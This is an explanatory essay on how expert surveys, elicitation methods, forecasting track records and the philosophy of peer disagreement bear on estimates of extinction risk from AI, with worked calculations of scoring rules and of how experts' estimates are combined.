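Grace defends the survey's 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26%, but it implies a rate of only about 10% for a mailing as large as hers, so 15% is respectable. Still, 85% of the people contacted did not respond. If half of the respondents answered "5% or more", only 7.5% of the people contacted gave that answer, and the nonrespondents' views can only be inferred.

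Grace has several reasons for thinking the inference is sound:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received payment, so they had a reason to take part other than worry.
- Some 95% of those who answered any question got to the end. Even if the missing people and those who skipped the extinction questions were all the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.
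- Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher extinction estimates.
- Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was again 5%.

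The last check rules out the idea that the headline figure came from people who were already worried about AI, but it relies on respondents who had thought "very little" about the subject. That meant, for example, that they couldn't remember thinking about it at all. These people are the most likely to have made up a number on the spot, and so the most likely to have given a very different one on Karger's form.

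In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who reinforce that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will go badly wrong. If most researchers share this bias, averaging their answers won't remove it, and comparing some researchers with others won't reveal it. This is plausible, but selection could also lower researchers' estimates of the risk, because few people choose work that they expect to contribute to human extinction, and some researchers who come to expect this resign.

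### Prompted probabilities and unprompted worries

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) avoided one of these problems by not mentioning extinction in their question. Their University College London survey found that about 3% of researchers worried most about an existential threat. Grace, who ran a competing survey, objects that only 4% of the researchers contacted replied, that the method of choosing them was not transparent, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. A low response rate could bias the result in either direction, so none of this shows that the true share is higher than 3%.

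Even two perfect samples would give different results, because the questions measure different things. The 3% is a share of people, whereas AI Impacts' 5% is a probability. If you ask parents what worries them most about their child's school, hardly any will say a fire, but if you ask them for the chance of a serious fire there in the next ten years, most will give a number above zero. An open question records whatever comes to mind first, so it misses a fear that ranks fourth, while a prompted question gets a number from everyone, including people who had no opinion until they read it.

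The 5% therefore doesn't show that researchers are thinking about extinction. Grace herself suspects that many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind, because some of their written comments described other disasters.

### Better ways to ask

Specialists in elicitation, the procedure by which experts are asked for their estimates, have developed several methods to reduce such distortions.

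In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds, and between rounds the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the experts' reasons. Anonymity frees junior researchers from having to defer to famous ones, and reading the reasons helps experts notice that they have misunderstood a question. But experts may also move towards the middle of the range just because it is the middle, which produces agreement without improving accuracy.

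The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. The letters stand for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. Giving the extremes first makes people look for reasons on both sides before they settle.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's figures and talk them through with a facilitator, who tries to clear up ambiguities and bring out evidence but doesn't push for consensus.
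3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of figures.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine these mathematically, often with a simple average.

For AI catastrophe, the last step, combining the experts' estimates, can change the result substantially. If one expert gives a probability of 0.1% and another gives 25%, their ordinary average is about 12.6%, but their geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 1.6%. The protocol can make both experts' views clearer, but it doesn't determine which average to use.

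The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives some experts more weight than others. Besides the real questions, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one they give three values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest value. Suppose an overconfident expert's results are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which here is about 0.006, whereas a perfect match scores 1. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving absurdly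 wide ones. Then

$$\text{weight} = \text{calibration score} \times \text{information score}$$

and an expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight at all.

Test questions are most useful when they resemble the real one. An engineer's accuracy on past dam failures is some evidence of their accuracy on the next dam. AI has never caused an extinction, so organisers would have to ask about nearer-term outcomes, such as next year's AI test scores or the cost of AI-enabled fraud, and hope that skill at those questions carries over to extinction risk.

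### What 272 experts said in three rounds

The largest recent attempt to apply one of these methods to AI is a Delphi study from MIT and the University of Queensland, published in full in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues). The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

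| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new safeguards | The same, with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

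The order of these five means very little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points. The percentages depend heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that small changes to such thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%.

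The form itself may also have raised the numbers. An expert with no idea who spread the 100 points evenly would give catastrophe 20% for every risk. An expert who put a few points in each box out of caution would still give it several percent, and the form makes it hard to express a chance of one in a million. Even with safeguards, none of the 24 risks came out below 5%. The study can't show how much of this is due to the boxes, but Karger's experiment gives reason to suspect that they had some effect.

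Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most, which allows a rare comparison of probability and concern within one panel. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of the experts picked it. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. Some of that gap arises because people could pick risks outside their own field, which they had not rated for severity.

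After three rounds, the experts still disagreed about the worst cases. Most expected "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe, especially for misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, where they had few past cases to judge from. They agreed more about who is exposed and who should act, though mainly at the extremes. When the median rating for a group was "extremely vulnerable", the panel reached the study's standard for consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when the median was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues think the disputes about vulnerability are largely factual, so better evidence could settle them, while disputes about who is responsible are largely about values. More rounds would probably not have done much to settle the disputes about responsibility.

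The panel in Saeri and colleagues' study consisted of specialists in AI risk with no measured forecasting record. The researchers warn that such people often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Some panellists had nominated themselves, and all rated the risks in their own fields, which may be the ones they fear most. The percentages therefore summarise what these experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet the researchers also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks, and they call for urgent action on that basis. That argument requires the percentages to be at least roughly right. Readers cannot check this from the published results, which are plain averages across the panel, not weighted by how experts performed on test questions.

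## Can the track record of forecasters show whose estimates to trust?

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, and most people similarly prefer to believe someone who has been right before. It has recently become possible to judge AI forecasters this way, because some forecasts from 2022 to 2025 about the speed of progress can now be checked. But nobody will ever be able to score a forecast of human extinction. A good record on progress therefore helps show whose extinction estimates to trust only if people who were right about progress are also more likely to be right about the danger.

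### How to score a forecast

Forecasting researchers mostly use two rules to score forecasts. Let $p$ be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let $x$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - x)^2$$

$$\text{logarithmic score} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the event happened} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

Written this way, both are penalties, so lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, on three events:

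| Event | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Brier (Ana / Ben) | Logarithmic (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 80% | 95% | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
| Did not happen | 30% | 10% | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
| Happened | 40% | 5% | 0.36 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 3.00 |
| Average | | | 0.16 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 1.05 |

Ben was closer on two of the three events but loses under both rules, because he was very confident about the third and wrong.

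Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely, and says so, can expect an average Brier penalty of 0.21. Saying 10% or 50% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.25. But a score means little without a comparison, since some questions are much easier than others. Someone who forecasts only near-certain events, such as whether the sun will rise, will have an excellent average score.

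### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The 2022 persuasion tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had known answers by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

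| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups predicted slower AI progress than actually occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How bad this looks depends on the scoring rule. On the Olympiad question, the Brier penalties are close, at 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, while the logarithmic penalties are farther apart, at 2.5 and 3.8.

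The experts' track record does not show that their 3% estimate for extinction deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all the resolved questions in their fields, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, and on green technology their medians were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and green technology expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen and carbon capture. That looks more like a general tendency to expect fast change than special insight, though two fields are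 too few to be sure.

Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat two crude algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

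A more recent review, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers 18 months of forecasts. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd is a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and included forecasts made for it. LEAP only began in mid-2025, so few of its questions have reached their deadlines, but two of the institute's reports already compare members' forecasts with results: *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the spring 2026 update on timelines.

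| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
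| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Some of these results are less reliable than they look. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the LiveCodeBench figure came from 15 problems, of which the winning model solved five, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The FrontierMath result is harder to dismiss. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and still expected only a third of the score that AI reached.

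Todd's count of misses is biased, though. Lehmann (2025) shows in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* that forecasts of whether something will happen by a certain date look too low if they are judged before that date. An event that happens early is recorded at once, but a failure to happen can't be recorded until the deadline. Lehmann's example is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, published in 2008. A large earthquake struck in 2019 in an area where the forecast had been under 10%, which looks like a mistake, but the many areas that have had no large earthquake can't count in the forecasts' favour until 2038. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 35 early results among 2,018 raised the measured frequency of events by 1.5 percentage points.

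In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems by 2040. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. That was startlingly early, but 60% is a decent forecast for something that happened. The researchers in a December 2024 survey did worse, with a median date of about 2054, and so did Todd, who had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd also predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high but can't yet count as a miss. The early-result bias can't explain the gap between 32% and 94%, but it does inflate the number of forecasts that look too slow.

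Todd's own misses also share a cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so one wrong guess produced several bad scores, which together are closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

A survey with a fixed deadline avoids the early-result problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecasts were close to right on most tests (40% on FrontierMath, for example, where the result was 40.7%) and slightly too high on one test of software repair. But they were far too low on revenue, at $16 billion for three companies that reached $30.4 billion. Most of the forecasters worked in AI, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that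 AI able to do every job would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction. So very worried people can forecast progress well. We don't know whether unworried people would have done worse, because hardly any took part. Forecasters who expected AI able to do every job by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, later revised to about 75%. In an earlier contest, covered by *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated growth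 in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, but not everything about AI.

### From speed to danger

Underestimating how fast AI will progress is a different mistake from underestimating how dangerous it is, so a forecaster who is surprised by every new model could still be right that none of them will kill anyone.

The two are connected, however. In LEAP's conditional forecasts, an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow (10% against 2%). That sounds like a strong link, but hardly anyone who misjudged the speed was certain of slow progress before and is certain of rapid progress now. Take an expert who thought slow, middling and rapid progress equally likely, and suppose the risk in the middling case is 5%. Their overall estimate was

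$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 5\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10\% \approx 5.7\%$$

After two years of surprises they might give rapid progress 60%, middling 30% and slow 10%:

$$0.1 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 7.7\%$$

The estimate rises by about a third, and complete certainty of rapid progress would take it to 10%, which is still less than double. Experts and superforecasters differed eightfold on extinction in 2022, and sceptics and worried participants differed more than a hundredfold in 2023, so errors about speed can't explain much of either gap. The factor of five is only the panel's judgement, and an individual's factor can differ. Someone whose estimate is low mainly because they expect AI to stall soon should revise it by much more.

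The tournament also allowed a direct check. If good forecasters of the near future saw the far future more clearly, the most accurate participants should have tended towards similar estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about any of the risks. A modest link is still possible, since 38 questions, only some of them about AI, measure skill rather poorly, but the result supports neither camp. The institute's original announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, adds that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and for the use of nuclear weapons. Their estimates seem to partly reflect a general outlook on the world.

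Forecasts about harm would be better evidence than forecasts about test scores, and the outcomes of a few are now known. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. In a separate study of biosecurity experts and forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found that most expected AI to reach a particular level of biological skill no earlier than 2030, but AI had already reached it in early 2025. The participants thought that recent AI abilities raised the risk of a human-caused epidemic two- to fivefold. Both results suggest that people have underestimated what AI could help someone do, though neither measures how often anyone does it.

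A cleaner test will come from LEAP, whose members forecast the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected them to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and $46 billion and $70 billion respectively by 2031. These forecasts concern actual harms that are measured every year, but those harms are far less severe than the death of 800 million people.

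The wording of a forecasting question limits what even a good score can show. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models were already out. It was still evidence about whether governments will react to danger in time, but it had no effect on the scoring.

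### How many forecasts would it take?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better track record may not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. Even if the first has the better record, they argue, that forecaster might be slightly better on everyday questions but wildly overestimate rare disasters, and no scoring rule would reveal it.

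Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and reports each true probability. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, so G gives a 1% chance to an event whose true probability is 0.2%. F is clearly the better forecaster, but they calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule.

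The sum is worth redoing. Call the true probability $q$ and G's floor $e$, here 0.01. F and G differ only when $q$ is below $e$, which is one question in a hundred. Averaged over all questions, G's extra penalty is

$$\text{logarithmic: } \int_0^e \left[ q \ln\frac{q}{e} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-e} \right] dq \approx \frac{e^2}{4}, \qquad \text{Brier: } \int_0^e (e-q)^2\, dq = \frac{e^3}{3}$$

These are tiny, at 0.000025 and 0.00000033. F's lead has to stand out from luck, and for a 95% chance that F is ahead, the number of questions $N$ must satisfy

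$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{V}{(\text{average gap})^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' penalties on a question. Everything depends on $V$, and $V$ depends on whether F and G answer the same questions.

| | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ if they answer different questions | 1/2 | 7/90 |
| Questions needed by each | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
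| $V$ if they answer the same questions | $e^2/4$ | $e^4/3$ |
| Questions needed | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Of these, questions where $q$ is under 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that the forecasters would answer different questions and left out constant factors, so they somewhat underestimated how many questions such a test would need. A test can instead give both forecasters the same questions. F and G make identical forecasts on 99 out of 100, so they get identical penalties on those and the luck cancels out. This reduces the number of questions needed from billions or trillions to around 100,000. Asking only about the rare events reduces it to about a thousand, though that figure is rough because only about five of those events would happen.

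Larger errors are even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If the 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A few hundred such forecasts are therefore enough to cast serious doubt on a habit of overestimating rare events ten-thousandfold, and Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call such a habit "empirically undetectable".

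Their practical conclusion is better supported than their arithmetic. The tournament has 38 resolved questions. The Metaculus data that Lehmann used held about 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the whole site, and no one person answered them all. Records that pool many people's forecasts are larger. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowd predicted, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. This is a reason to trust crowds more, but it is little help in deciding which expert to believe.

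Real forecasting contests can separate better forecasters from worse ones when the gap is large. Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against AI forecasting programs on the same questions. The professionals won clearly in three of the four rounds between mid-2024 and mid-2025, by 11 to 20 points. In summer 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

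Small probabilities are much harder to confirm than to refute. Distinguishing one in a million from one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent questions on which the event never happened, so no plausible record would be enough to confirm the second forecaster's estimate of one in a million. As with Cooke's test questions, skill also may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with a fine record on elections announcing, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which nobody would believe.

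They also advise anyone who must rely on these estimates to prefer the superforecasters, because earlier research found that specialists forecast worse. But in the tournament's results since then, the groups were about equally accurate overall, and the specialists did better on AI.

### The penalty for saying zero

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is 1. Seven people in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero. They risked no penalty under either rule, because nobody would be alive to score them if they were wrong.

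Narayanan and Kapoor think this asymmetry inflates estimates. They say a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should rationally report its upper end, which isn't quite right. Suppose an expert thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under the logarithmic rule, the expert gets a better expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, than by reporting 1%. But the average is still close to the top of the range, and fifty times higher than 0.01%, the midpoint in terms of multiples. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in a footnote, suggesting that the median may be closer to what people mean by their true belief. The average is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, though, because nearly all of the expected harm comes from the case in which the risk is 1%.

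### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get near the truth, each forecaster's best strategy is to do the same. The method did as well as ordinary scoring in tests on questions with checkable answers, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the 2022 tournament used it for its long-range questions.

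Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers relies on two assumptions that are shaky for AI extinction. The first is that more effort brings people closer to the truth, which requires evidence for them to find. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say, but they have had one since the tournament published its medians. A participant in a second tournament could start from one of those medians, 3% or 0.38%, adjust a little for the news, and score well without thinking about AI at all. If many participants did this, the answers would cluster more tightly, and an observer could mistake that for growing knowledge.

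The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might mean that perceptive people worry less, or that people with low estimates predicted the group well simply because they belonged to its majority. The second explanation is plausible because 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were mostly low, and people tend to assume that others think as they do.

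## How far should an expert defer to those who disagree?

Track records don't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, and long debate hardly changed the estimates of the forecasters who tried it. So an expert who puts the risk at 0.1%, and knows that equally informed people put it at 25%, still has to decide how much weight to give their estimate. Philosophers study this problem as *peer disagreement*, where a peer is someone you consider about as likely as yourself to get the question right.

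### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the standard example. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, and a friend, just as confident, gets $45. You have both done this many times, and when you disagreed, each of you was right about half the time. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. He says much the same about two weather forecasters with equal records who study the same data, when one predicts a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%.

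You can't reply that the share is $43 and so your friend must have made a mistake, because she could argue the same way from $45. Christensen's rule is to judge who probably made the mistake without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. Under this rule, you could still keep your answer if your friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, because you have checked your answer against common sense and she evidently hasn't checked hers.

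Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this position the *equal weight view* and defends it with an example. You and a friend judge a long series of close horse races and never learn which horses won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you had been right about seventy times. You would then consider yourself the better judge, even though you had learned only that you disagreed. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that if you started out as equals, your confidence must be 50%.

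Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. For example, one person may correctly give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, while another misreads the same evidence and gives it 0.8. Under that view, both should move to 0.5, however strong the evidence was. Similarly, two careless people may give 0.7 and 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.3. If they compare notes and both move to 0.8, the view implies that they are now reasonable, although neither was before.

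Kelly would weigh both the original evidence and the fact that other people interpret it differently. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if many colleagues independently reject it, but the proof is still a reason to believe the result. People who reason well often can't tell that they have, so Kelly thinks even someone who reasoned correctly should move somewhat toward the opposing view.

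Kelly's position gives experts less reason to stand firm on AI risk than it may seem to. A proof is about as strong as evidence gets, but the case for or against human extinction from AI depends heavily on untested theory. An expert can therefore hardly claim that the argument alone outweighs the doubts of many informed people who have studied it.

### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for much more deference than most people practise: in virtually all cases, you should give your own conviction no more weight than a single peer's.

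His best argument takes an outsider's point of view. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about the tree but knows how reliable they both are. Oliver should say 60%, and over thousands of such trees he would make smaller errors than if he leaned towards either of them. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows. If Adam stays above 60%, he is giving his own opinion extra weight because it is his. He can't justify this by the shape of the leaves, because he already counted them when he arrived at 80%.

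Lewis's impression is that even contrarians admired for their judgement are wrong more often than right, though they beat chance, but he offers no count. He is replying to the stories people often tell of mavericks who defied the experts and were right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was among the first to warn about smarter-than-human AI, attacked this way of thinking, which he calls modesty, in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, asks when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that modest people ignore what they know about themselves. Someone who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them has evidence of being more reliable than average. Modesty, as Yudkowsky understands it, requires this person to set that evidence aside because any crank would also claim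 to reason unusually well. The same logic implies that you should now think there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep, since dreamers usually believe they are awake. You don't think this, because the details of waking life are evidence that you are awake, whether or not a dreamer could use them.

Lewis can accept the dream example as a good argument against ignoring details, since he doesn't ask anyone to ignore them. He gives more weight to people with more knowledge or better track records, and asks those who dismiss the experts, "How are you better?" Training in good reasoning is a fair answer if people with that training are right more often.

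Yudkowsky's other challenge is harder to meet. He argues that most people believe in God, so modest people who don't are already using their own judgement about when to defer. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts the number of believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and he gives more weight to better-informed groups, who lean towards atheism. His reasoning is defensible, but it relies on a lot of personal judgement, and he admits that nobody can start from a pure outside view.

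Modesty also seems to undermine itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Lewis concedes that only a minority of the relevant experts share his kind of view, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He responds by being modest about everything except modesty, a solution he calls inelegant.

In practice the two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky describes spending two months on a written lesson about *sunk costs*, the mistake of persisting with something because of what you have already put into it. His colleague Anna Salamon had wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. The written lesson failed, and Yudkowsky became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He learned from experience to defer to Salamon, whereas Lewis would have had him defer from the start. Experts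 can't learn from experience whose judgment to trust about human extinction, so a great deal depends on how much they defer to begin with.

### Who is a peer on AI risk?

Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research is about how to handle uncertainty about AI risk, writes in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* that his view kept changing with whatever he was reading, and that people who knew far more than he did disagreed with him. He tried to be modest by giving wide ranges. He puts the chance of AI at or above human level within 10 to 40 years at between 5% and 95%, and the chance of permanent catastrophe, if such AI arrives, at between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives an overall risk of between 0.005% and about 90%, which rules out very little.

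Much of Englander's difficulty is deciding who the experts are. Safety specialists know the arguments, but they chose the field because they were worried, and working in it may have biased them further. The broader group of AI researchers knows how the systems work, but he finds that many who speak up haven't carefully considered the arguments they reject. Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on other subjects.

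Lewis discusses a similar case from the early 1940s. Explosives experts would probably have said that vastly more powerful explosives were not coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said they were. The physicists were the better group to ask because the question was really about physics. The question of whether AI will kill everyone involves machine learning, how governments react, and how far theoretical arguments can be trusted, and no single group is expert in all of that. Lewis suggests watching who changes their mind when the groups talk. Hardly anyone did in the adversarial collaboration of 2023, so this test doesn't show which group to defer to.

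Elga's account helps explain why each side finds it so easy to dismiss the other. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't consider Beth equally likely to be right about abortion. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require her to split the difference. Ann can't judge Beth neutrally by her other abilities either, because the two may disagree about which abilities make someone good at ethics. The same could happen with AI, where a superforecaster may consider a forecasting record the best qualification, while a safety specialist may prefer years spent studying the arguments.

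Elga thinks, though, that the equal weight view requires much more deference than most people show. He exempts only disagreements so deep that little common ground remains, and it would be too convenient for AI experts to use this exemption to ignore everyone on the other side. The sceptics and worried participants of 2023 had enough in common for each side to give the other's estimate substantial weight.

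Englander says he would change his view most for someone with clear expertise who has carefully considered the opposing case, especially if that person disagrees with close colleagues. He would hardly change it if one more researcher at Yudkowsky's institute agreed with Yudkowsky. He also looks for concessions, and finds that many sceptics accept much of what the worried side claims, which is partly why his upper limits are so high. Concessions are good evidence about the points conceded. But a catastrophe may require several things to go wrong, and a sceptic who concedes all but one of them can still consistently give a very low overall probability.

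### How many independent opinions are there?

Lewis compares a crowd to repeated readings from a poor thermometer. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. But Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". A hundred graduates who took their view from the same teacher add little to that teacher's opinion. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford almost all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it.

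A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two people in a group of $n$ have correlation $\rho$, the group's average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent people:

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation were 0.2, the 59 people in the 2026 summit poll would count as about five independent opinions, and if it were 0.5, they would count as two. At 0.5, even the 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey would count as only two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk, so these figures are illustrations. But many worried experts rely on the same few arguments, such as instrumental convergence, and many sceptics rely on the same observation that the world usually changes slowly. If one of these premises is wrong, everyone who relies on it is wrong in the same direction.

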